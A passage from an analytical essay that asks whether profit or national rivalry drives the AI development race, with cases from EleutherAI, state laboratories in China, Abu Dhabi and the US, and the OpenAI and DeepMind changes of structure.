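- Releases come with a lag, and the lab has a head start until it publishes. By Gan's formula for the odds, a lab that finishes six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44 per cent chance of winning instead of 33. A week's head start adds less than half a percentage point.
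- Labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry with that research.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Projects such as EleutherAI are further from the ideal, because the companies they follow don't publish in return. OpenAI could read everything EleutherAI published. EleutherAI had to assemble its own training dataset, the Pile, partly because OpenAI had given few details of its training data. In Gan's model, an open project whose findings help all the companies equally leaves the competition between them as strong as before and gives safety researchers less time.

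### Why an open project might hurry

An open project might hurry for at least four reasons, and they have different implications for the dispute about profit.

| Reason | What we would expect to see | Bearing on the profit explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | The project tries to publish before others and claim a record | Shows that people can race without owners, but not how much profit adds |
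| Imitation | Its projects follow companies' releases | None, unless we know why the companies move at the pace they do |
| Late publication | It keeps findings private until it is ready to release a model | Little, because a head start is useful to any developer that wants to win |
| An outside deadline | It rushes to use computers while they are available | None, because this isn't racing |

Prestige matters most to the dispute, because it would make an open project race for its own reasons, as scientists do when they compete to publish first. EleutherAI had some interest in prestige. Phang and colleagues worried about being scooped, which means that someone else publishes an idea first and gets the credit. Well-funded laboratories could easily do this because EleutherAI's discussions were open to anyone. But the group decided that working in public was worth losing some credit, so prestige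 doesn't seem to have been its main concern. Its openness also makes fear of publishing late an unlikely reason for any hurry.

Imitation is a better explanation than racing for EleutherAI's work, and an outside deadline is a better explanation for BigScience's. So neither project is much evidence that developers without owners race. Neither had enough computing power to overtake OpenAI, so they aren't evidence that such developers hold back either.

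### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Open projects also depend on companies to distribute what they make. EleutherAI has hundreds of models on Hugging Face, a company that Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, gave the price as $12.93 billion and wrote that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Regulators still had to clear it, and there was no report by late 2026 that it had closed.

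The deal would give Nvidia ownership of a service that many noncommercial projects share, and Nvidia already sells most of the chips they use. It would not turn a public service into a business, because Hugging Face was already a company. Lilly's *It's Official* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and regarded concentration of power as the biggest risk in AI. In the summer of 2026 he approached Nvidia. He said Hugging Face needed more resources, scale and visibility, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. OpenAI's founders had turned to investors for similar reasons.

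Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep at least the first promise, because it gains when people run more models, whoever built them. For the same reason, owning Hugging Face gives Nvidia no obvious motive to rush any particular open project. But if Nvidia starts offering free computing power through the site, it will be able to influence which models volunteers can build, as CoreWeave did when it offered EleutherAI enough GPUs to copy GPT-3.

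## State developers and rivalry between countries

A government often sets up an AI laboratory because it worries that another country is ahead. Such a laboratory differs from a company both in having no shareholders and in having a rival state, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of profit. In other respects, a state laboratory seems a better test of the profit explanation than a volunteer project. Its government may be rich enough to buy the chips it needs, and it doesn't have to wait for a company to release something worth copying.

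Suppose pressure from investors shortens a company's development schedule by six months. The government then nationalises the company, which removes that pressure, but the minister in charge wants to beat a neighbouring country and keeps the shorter schedule. An observer who sees that the schedule hasn't changed might wrongly conclude that the investors never affected it. To isolate the investors' effect, the observer would need a state laboratory whose government doesn't care which country comes first, but such a government has little reason to fund a frontier laboratory.

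### Three government projects

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit institute that opened in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. It started work on its Wu Dao models in late 2020, a few months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and presented Wu Dao 2.0 in mid-2021. Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but this overstates the difference between the models because Wu Dao 2.0 used only some of its parameters on any one input, while GPT-3 used all of them.

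Nobody owns BAAI, but its researchers could own stakes in companies. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led Wu Dao, co-founded Zhipu AI, which is now listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. BAAI's training software could run on Chinese supercomputers as well as ordinary GPUs, but most GPUs came from Nvidia. In March 2025 the American government barred American companies from supplying the institute without a licence. If BAAI has built smaller models since then, a shortage of chips could explain it just as well as a lack of shareholders.

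Another state-backed institute in the same city took a different approach. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). As Transformer reports, he thinks AGI will need to interact with the physical world. The two institutes have the same foreign rival, so they probably differ because their scientists disagree about AI.

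Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, founded in 2020, belongs to the emirate's government research council. It released a Falcon model with 40 billion parameters in the spring of 2023 and one with 180 billion that September. The government wants an economy that depends less on oil. According to the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, the United Arab Emirates and its rival Saudi Arabia are also building their own AI industries partly to gain an advantage in the region.

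Abu Dhabi's government can also seek revenue from its models, as a private owner would. Under the first licence for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, businesses had to pay 10 per cent of any revenue above $1 million earned with it. The institute dropped this royalty within days, but later in 2023 the research council started a company, AI71, to sell products based on Falcon. The institute trained the largest Falcon on up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon, so a new American export rule could have delayed the model even if Abu Dhabi's own plans had not changed.

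Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He said the United States was in a race for global technology dominance and compared the project's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He ordered the US Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train AI models for research. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

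Private companies joined Genesis almost immediately. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The project also depends on manufacturing in Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's US-designed chips are made. A comparison between Genesis and the American AI companies would suffer from interference, because those companies supply the project and may gain from its results.

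The stated aims of these projects suggest that governments can want AI quickly for reasons other than profit, but they don't show how quickly each government would have moved without a foreign rival. All three projects relied on chips from companies that also sell to the commercial developers, so we can't infer from them what a state would do outside an economy run on private capital.

### OpenAI and China in 2017

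Rivalry between countries can also affect a private nonprofit. OpenAI was still one in July 2017, when Musk suggested by email that China's AI plan was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed. According to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk wanted for-profit structure in 2017*, he wrote that from 2018 OpenAI would need to become a for-profit company working on both AI research and hardware.

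As the word "another" suggests, Musk already had other reasons. In November 2015 he had told Sam Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be a better structure. Sutskever had asked for far more computing power a month before the China email. Musk's fear that China would take OpenAI's work was no reason to change its structure, because a for-profit company is no harder to steal from than a nonprofit. The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about China when they discussed a new structure, but only weak evidence that China was why they wanted one.

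OpenAI also used the rivalry to ask for money. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's leaders were already hoping for shares in a future company, but even a nonprofit with no such plans would have needed money and so had a reason to make this pitch.

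### Two ways to draw the arrows

Altman's pitch raises the harder problem of where the foreign rivalry came from. The answer determines whether comparing only developers that face the same rivalry would keep it from distorting the result.

On the security reading, governments are afraid of each other for reasons that have nothing to do with AI companies:

- Fear of another country → the government believes it is in a race → it gives contracts to AI companies, which grow.
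- Fear of another country → the government believes it is in a race → its state laboratory hurries.

Rivalry is then a true confounder. Countries with large AI companies have hurried state laboratories, but only because the same fear produced both.

On the profit reading, the companies come first:

- AI companies want contracts and light regulation → they promote talk of a race → the government believes it is in a race → its state laboratory hurries.

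In this case, rivalry is a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. Salt, for example, causes strokes by raising blood pressure. A doctor who compared only people with the same blood pressure would greatly underestimate the danger of salt. Similarly, a researcher who compared only countries with the same sense of rivalry would miss the influence profit had through that rivalry.

The two readings can fit the same data. In a hypothetical example, twenty countries each have one state laboratory, which takes 12 months to build a model if its government believes it is in a race and 24 months if it doesn't.

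| Countries | Government believes it is in a race | Government doesn't | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with large AI companies | 8 laboratories, 12 months each | 2 laboratories, 24 months each | 14.4 months |
| Ten without | 2 laboratories, 12 months each | 8 laboratories, 24 months each | 21.6 months |

State laboratories in countries with large AI companies are 7.2 months faster on average. But every laboratory takes 12 months if its government believes it is in a race and 24 months if it does not, so adjusting for rivalry removes the whole difference. This result is correct on the security reading, because the companies never affected the laboratories, but badly wrong on the profit reading, because the companies caused all 7.2 months by persuading governments that they were in a race.

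If both readings are partly true, the companies' real effect is probably between zero and 7.2 months, though even these limits may be wrong. Suppose that a government may believe in a race either because companies persuade it or because it has a hostile neighbour, and that a hostile neighbour also leads it to cancel safety reviews. Among governments that believe in a race, those without large AI companies must then have a hostile neighbour, so their laboratories will be the most hurried. A researcher who adjusted for rivalry would conclude that AI companies slow state laboratories down.

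The history of the rivalry between countries matters more here than the speed of the laboratories, because we need to know who persuaded whom. More data on speed would not help.

### Companies that promote the race

The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. The deal does not settle whether profit drives the race, since a government might pay an AI company because the company had alarmed it about rival countries or because the government was already alarmed.

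Campaigns against regulation are better evidence that profit drives the race, because a company can gain from them whether or not China is a threat. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and the group's head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and it cited China in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

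Researchers outside the industry have drawn similar conclusions. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms race benefits American AI companies because it wins them the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases of groups exaggerating foreign threats when they had inside information and something to gain. But they think some people who promote the race believe in it. A company can sincerely hold a belief that it profits from, so who gained is weaker evidence of motive than it seems.

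The profit motive has no single effect on rivalry with China. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad and has called American export controls misguided, while Anthropic, which builds models and would benefit if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, wants the controls tightened. A trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed stronger controls. The overall effect depends on which companies the government listens to.

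This may explain why the American idea of winning has changed so much. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts a military idea of victory, in which a country guards its best systems, with an economic one that resembles a contest for oil. Officials under Joe Biden mostly held the first idea and restricted chip sales. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant having the world run on American technology, a goal toward which selling chips to China can count as progress.

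The US administration called its July 2025 plan "Winning the Race", but around the same time it decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which annoyed national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. The decisions also suggest that commercial interests sometimes outweighed fear of China, though Sacks argued that selling the chips was better strategy because it would keep China from developing its own.

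### Fears that companies did not invent

There is also good evidence for the security explanation, much of it from before the lobbying of 2025. American worries about an AI race began in 2017 with a Chinese government plan. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those rules cost American chip companies sales, so the industry as a whole is unlikely to have sought them for profit.

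The people behind the 2022 rules included Jason Matheny, who had studied risks of human extinction at Oxford University. Many in these circles came to believe that whichever country built AGI first might gain a lasting advantage. They also had ties to the industry. Matheny had worked for a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and several of its members came from technology companies. In 2021 the commission recommended both tighter export controls and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The same people were therefore spreading both security fears and commercial hopes.

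A government that has accepted this fear may take risks that no shareholder would ask for. Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare the situation to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They suggest that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. In the Armstrong model, these officials would have an enmity close to 1, and a laboratory working for them would cut its precautions as far as any company. Two of the three men had money or a career in the AI industry, but those interests don't explain why they would warn against a race.

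More recent decisions are also easier to explain by fear than by lobbying. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's government threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The rules shrink the market for American chips, although American model developers may benefit.

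Once two governments start responding to each other, it may no longer matter who first alarmed them. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball, with each side giving the other a reason to go further. Suppose a company exaggerates a foreign threat, its government restricts chip exports, and the other country builds its own chip industry in response. The threat is now real, and officials have good reason to fear it. A researcher who interviewed them would find sincere security fears and record rivalry as a confounder, even though the profit motive started the sequence.

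The rivalry between the United States and China probably would have arisen without AI companies. But the companies have used it to win contracts and oppose regulation, which has probably intensified it. A comparison of developers is therefore likely to understate the influence of profit if it adjusts fully for rivalry, and to overstate it if it ignores rivalry. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say by how much.

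### Does China want the same thing?

Many people who study Chinese policy doubt that China's leaders are trying to build AGI first. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the leaders ask what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It aims to get industries to use AI, with economic growth and an ageing population as the most pressing concerns. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require.

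Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no clear sign that China is trying to get there before the United States. They limit this judgement to China's public behaviour. A secret programme is hard to rule out, though one that needed enormous data centres would be difficult to hide.

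In late 2026, the claim that China's leaders give priority to applications over AGI was still fairly strong, but it had become harder to say that nobody in China was pursuing AGI. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March, includes a promise to explore ways of developing general AI, but does not commit the country to any of them. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and a state-backed fund has invested in DeepSeek.

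China's aims are also hard to separate from its constraints. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argues that a strategy of spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of industrial data. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so it would make little sense for them to rely entirely on building larger models. If American export controls helped to create the chip shortage, China's interest in applications is partly a result of the rivalry and might change if Chinese chips improved.

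China could be racing even if it focuses on applications. A government that rushed AI into hospitals and factories with too little testing because it feared falling behind would be racing, even if it were not pursuing AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as racing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, and attributes this to industry constraints as well as government policy.

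If China's leaders don't want AGI soon, the American belief that they do could still make American developers hurry. In Tan's model, a developer goes ahead because it expects its rival to, and a mistaken expectation has the same effect as a correct one. Under the coordination-failure explanation, developers would then be trapped partly by a misunderstanding, and better information could weaken the trap. But the American belief could also become true, as Rendall and colleagues warn, if China decides it has to respond to America's race.

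### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments now have a way to exchange some of this information. After Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

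The details were still unclear two months later. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). By the time Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the newspaper reported, their governments had agreed in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of incidents, but hadn't settled what it would cover or how it would work.

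After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two governments had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

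These agreements do not show which of the two readings of rivalry is correct. A government that sincerely fears an accident would want to hear about one quickly, and a company that profits from talk of a race loses nothing when officials exchange warnings. A shared limit on the speed of development would be a better test, because it could reduce sales as well as danger, but neither government has proposed one in these talks. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

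The agreements could still make each government a little less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack, and shared testing methods could make caution easier, but they barely reduce the pressure to hurry. In an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

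## Conversion to commercial forms and the selection of cases

Discussions of the AI race mostly draw their examples from frontier developers, because people have heard of them. Choosing examples this way can completely hide the effect of profit, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 companies and 100 nonprofits set out to build AI. If ownership strongly affects whether a developer races, perhaps 80 of the companies race but only 10 of the nonprofits do. If ownership makes no difference, 80 of each race. If every developer that races reaches the frontier and no others do, then all the nonprofits at the frontier will be racing in both cases.

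The observer's only clue is the number of nonprofits they meet, which is 10 in the first world and 80 in the second. But a shortage of money can remove this clue. If owners make no difference and only one in eight racing nonprofits can raise enough capital to keep up, the observer again meets 10.

| | Owners matter | Owners make no difference | Owners make no difference, but nonprofits lack capital |
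|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that race | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Nonprofits that race | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Companies at the frontier | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Nonprofits at the frontier | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Share of frontier nonprofits that race | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The real filter is probably less strict. Suppose half of all racing developers reach the frontier, along with one in twenty of those that don't race. If owners matter, so that 80 per cent of all companies race but only 10 per cent of nonprofits do, then about 98 per cent of frontier companies would be racing, compared with 53 per cent of frontier nonprofits. Comparing frontier developers would understate the effect of owners but still show its direction. However, the comparison would require a fair number of frontier nonprofits, and so far there has been perhaps one, OpenAI before 2019.

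### Nonprofits that stayed away

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025. He had criticised the race in Silicon Valley as dangerous, and LawZero (2025) promised its researchers an environment that puts safety before commercial imperatives. According to Verdict, its nonprofit form should also shield it from market and political pressure. LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is designed to understand the world without acting in it, whereas the leading companies are building agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

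LawZero stayed out of the contest to build the best agents, but it has not given up on powerful AI. Bengio writes that it wants to create a machine that is "both highly capable and safe-by-design".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was founded in 2000 under another name to build an AI more intelligent than people. Its founders came to think that nobody knew how to do this safely, and the institute now campaigns for an international halt to its development. In 2026, the board of Ai2 asked whether keeping pace with the largest companies was a good use of charitable money.

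Lists of AI developers tend to leave out nonprofits that decline to build the largest models, because these lists rank developers by model performance or the computing power used. Defining a developer as an organisation that builds AI models excludes the Berkeley institute altogether, although it is about the clearest case of a nonprofit that decided not to race.

Adding these nonprofits to the list would make the count fairer, but it wouldn't show that their legal form made them cautious. Bengio already thought the race was dangerous when he chose a nonprofit, so his beliefs may explain both the form and the caution. LawZero also had little choice but to stay out of the race, since it had raised $30 million from donors by its launch (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI raised about four thousand times as much in a single round in March 2026.

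Conversion, a change from a non-commercial form to one that can pay investors, can distort the count in the opposite direction. Take the world where owners make no difference and 80 of the 100 developers in each group race, and suppose that 70 of the racing nonprofits become companies to raise money. There are now 170 companies, 150 of them racing, and 30 nonprofits, 10 of them racing. An observer who counts every developer, at the frontier or not, finds that 88 per cent of companies race but only 33 per cent of nonprofits do, and wrongly concludes that owners make developers race. The gap arose because racing nonprofits converted to raise money.

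### OpenAI before and after

Following one developer through a conversion seems to avoid the problem of choosing cases, because the mission and many of the staff stay the same while the investors' claims change. OpenAI is the obvious developer to follow because it has changed its form twice and is preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

| Date | Step | What it meant for investors |
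|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced a capped-profit company under the nonprofit | They could earn returns up to a cap |
| October 2025 | The company became a public benefit corporation | They held ordinary shares without a cap |
| June 2026 | OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO | They came closer to being able to sell their shares on a stock exchange |
| September 2026 | Sam Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026 | They had to wait |
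| Late 2026 | OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027 | They were still waiting |

Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports the last step, relaying a Financial Times report of 1 December. A few weeks earlier, Greg Brockman said at a conference that he thought OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027, but he announced no date, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026).

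The firm-level profit explanation fairly clearly implies that OpenAI should have sped up most after March 2019, when outside investors could first expect a return. The change in 2025 should have mattered less, because the old cap had given investors little reason to want a slower pace. The coordination-failure explanation predicts little change in pace on either date unless OpenAI's rivals changed too.

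Unfortunately, OpenAI's speed before and after these dates can't show which prediction is right.

### Conversion as a result of the race

People who have just bought running shoes run more than they did a month earlier. The shoes may help a little, but mostly these people bought them because they had decided to run. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders changed the company's legal form because they had decided to grow. In an October 2022 message published by OpenAI, one of them wrote that they had seen no alternative, given the capital they needed. The writer added that the board could cancel all the investors' equity if safety required it, so the 2019 investors had a weaker claim than ordinary shareholders.

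The second conversion had the same purpose. The company needed billions of dollars for new models and data centres, and Fortune (2025) reported that people saw ordinary shares and a possibly stronger voice for shareholders as critical to raising the money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." This suggests that Taylor already expected artificial general intelligence soon and was arranging the company accordingly.

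OpenAI's progress also helped bring about its change of legal form. On 11 August 2017 its program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Elon Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step: "This is the triggering event." The negotiations over a for-profit company followed. A comparison of OpenAI's achievements under each legal form would therefore show success both before and after the conversion, with the earlier success partly causing the conversion.

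Even if OpenAI had converted for no particular reason, it would have gained money and investors at the same time. Suppose a laboratory takes 24 months to build a model before it converts and 12 months afterwards. More chips might account for nine of the 12 months saved and pressure from investors for three, or the reverse. Only the months saved through investor pressure support the firm-level profit explanation, because a nonprofit given the same chips would also have saved time.

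### Changes that began too early or happened elsewhere

Economists often account for other changes over time by adding a comparison group, a method called difference in differences. Suppose the converted laboratory now takes 14 months to develop each model instead of 24. A rival whose form never changed goes from 20 months to 14, perhaps because better chips helped both. Subtracting the rival's six-month reduction from the laboratory's ten leaves four months attributable to the conversion.

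This subtraction works only if the conversion doesn't affect the rival. If the rival saved three of its six months by hurrying in response to the newly funded laboratory, then shared causes account for only three months and the conversion for seven, so the subtraction has removed part of the effect it was meant to measure. AI developers watch each other so closely that it is hard to think of a frontier company that would have ignored OpenAI's conversion.

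Rivals also influence OpenAI. *OpenAI files for IPO*, by Eadicicco and Duffy, reports that the company filed in June 2026, just after Anthropic announced plans to go public. In May, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI. If OpenAI sped up that summer, the cause could have been pressure from its expected shareholders or competition with Anthropic, which had just overtaken it in valuation.

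Another difficulty is that people act on changes they expect. In September 2017, two months after Brockman proposed a for-profit company, Musk had an adviser register a public benefit corporation for the purpose, eight years before OpenAI adopted that form. OpenAI's leaders were already thinking about their future shares that autumn. If the laboratory in the example had already cut its schedule from 30 months to 24 because its staff expected to convert, an observer who used 24 months as the baseline would miss the six-month reduction.

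An expected IPO could make a developer move faster or more cautiously. Executives may want a more impressive model to show investors, or they may want to avoid an embarrassing accident just before the sale.

It is also hard to say when the nonprofit's power over OpenAI changed. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, nearly all of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he got his job back within days. Two of the directors who had voted to fire him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The episode showed the board that it couldn't easily dismiss the chief executive, but an observer who looks only for changes in legal form would miss it, because OpenAI's legal form stayed the same.

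### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It published only a small version, with about a twelfth as many parameters, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

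These dates fit the profit explanation well. OpenAI withheld a model it thought dangerous while it was a nonprofit. It then created a company, received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July, and released the model within eight months of the company's creation.

But OpenAI had said in February, before the conversion, that it would review its decision after six months. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI could no longer keep that capability from the public by waiting. By November OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A nonprofit with no ties to Microsoft could have decided to release the full model for the same reasons. The copy matters most for the dispute over racing, because restraint achieves little when others will go ahead anyway. The developers in Tan's model don't wait for the same reason.

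The release of GPT-2 also fits badly with a simple desire for revenue. A company that wanted to make money from the model would have kept the weights and charged for access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. By then OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons not to publish its models, so outside observers couldn't tell which explained its decisions. This makes it risky to use GPT-2's staged release to judge how cautious OpenAI was before investors arrived. Even in 2019, some critics suspected that OpenAI had withheld the model partly to attract attention.

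GPT-2 also can't show how the conversion affected the speed of development, because OpenAI finished training the model before it converted. GPT-3 is more relevant. OpenAI described it in May 2020, about 15 months after GPT-2, and it had over a hundred times as many parameters. Training it took much more computing power, which Microsoft's investment helped provide. We would expect this timing if investors pushed OpenAI to hurry, but also if they only paid for something its researchers had wanted since 2017.

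### The postponed IPO

OpenAI seems at first to have put its mission ahead of profit when it decided to delay its IPO. Altman said it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public with so much happening in AI safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so it could make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

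The delay also had financial reasons, which reporters described first. In June OpenAI's advisers were recommending that it wait until 2027, because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had done poorly after its own IPO. The Decoder reported that Altman was pushing for a valuation of $1 trillion. Its article *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reports that he had also told employees AI might soon change so much that there would be good reasons to stay private. Altman may well have been sincere about safety in September, but the delay would probably have happened anyway.

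Later events strengthened the financial case for waiting, since a company that struggles to attract private investors has an obvious reason to delay a public offering. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide, as Exame reports.

Delaying an IPO does not mean slowing down research. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that an IPO was just "another fundraise" and that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. With that much money, OpenAI could race as a private company.

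Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* pointed out in September that Anthropic's IPO plans seemed unaffected by Dario Amodei's call to slow the improvement of AI models. In November the company listed on the Nasdaq and raised more than $100 billion, including the proceeds of a private share sale, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026). Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about a slowdown but kept OpenAI private, so the date of an IPO is evidently weak evidence of how fast a company's head wants to develop AI.

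### Musk's lawsuit

A court might have been able to establish why OpenAI converted. Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by turning a nonprofit into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and Musk, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive and former OpenAI directors testified over three weeks.

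On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman stresses in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. IBTimes' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that the cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors found that any harm to him had happened before those dates.

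The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders converted it for money. Musk promised to appeal, but the May verdict was still the latest outcome reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a news report from early December.

The testimony and documents from Musk's lawsuit are more useful for the dispute about profit than a ruling on the merits would have been, though the two sides selected them to win the case. A ruling would have decided whether OpenAI's leaders had made a binding promise to Musk, whether they had broken it and whether they had gained unfairly. They could have broken such a promise without developing AI any faster, or kept it and still raced Google.

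### DeepMind's attempt to leave

DeepMind tried to change in the opposite direction. After Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their proposals was a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google refused, and the talks ended that year. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

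Since DeepMind never became independent, nobody can compare its pace under Google with its pace as an independent laboratory. Its failure to gain independence helps explain why such comparisons are scarce. An owner has little reason to release a laboratory that might win the race, but may be willing to let go of one that has fallen behind. Most of the laboratories that leave commercial ownership are therefore likely to be slow already, and someone who studied them could easily conclude that leaving had slowed them down.

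Independence might not have slowed DeepMind much. Its founders objected to who would control the technology, not to how fast it was being developed. Nearly all of DeepMind's income came from Google and its sister companies, so an independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money and chips, and might have ended up with investors much like OpenAI's.

### A conversion worth studying

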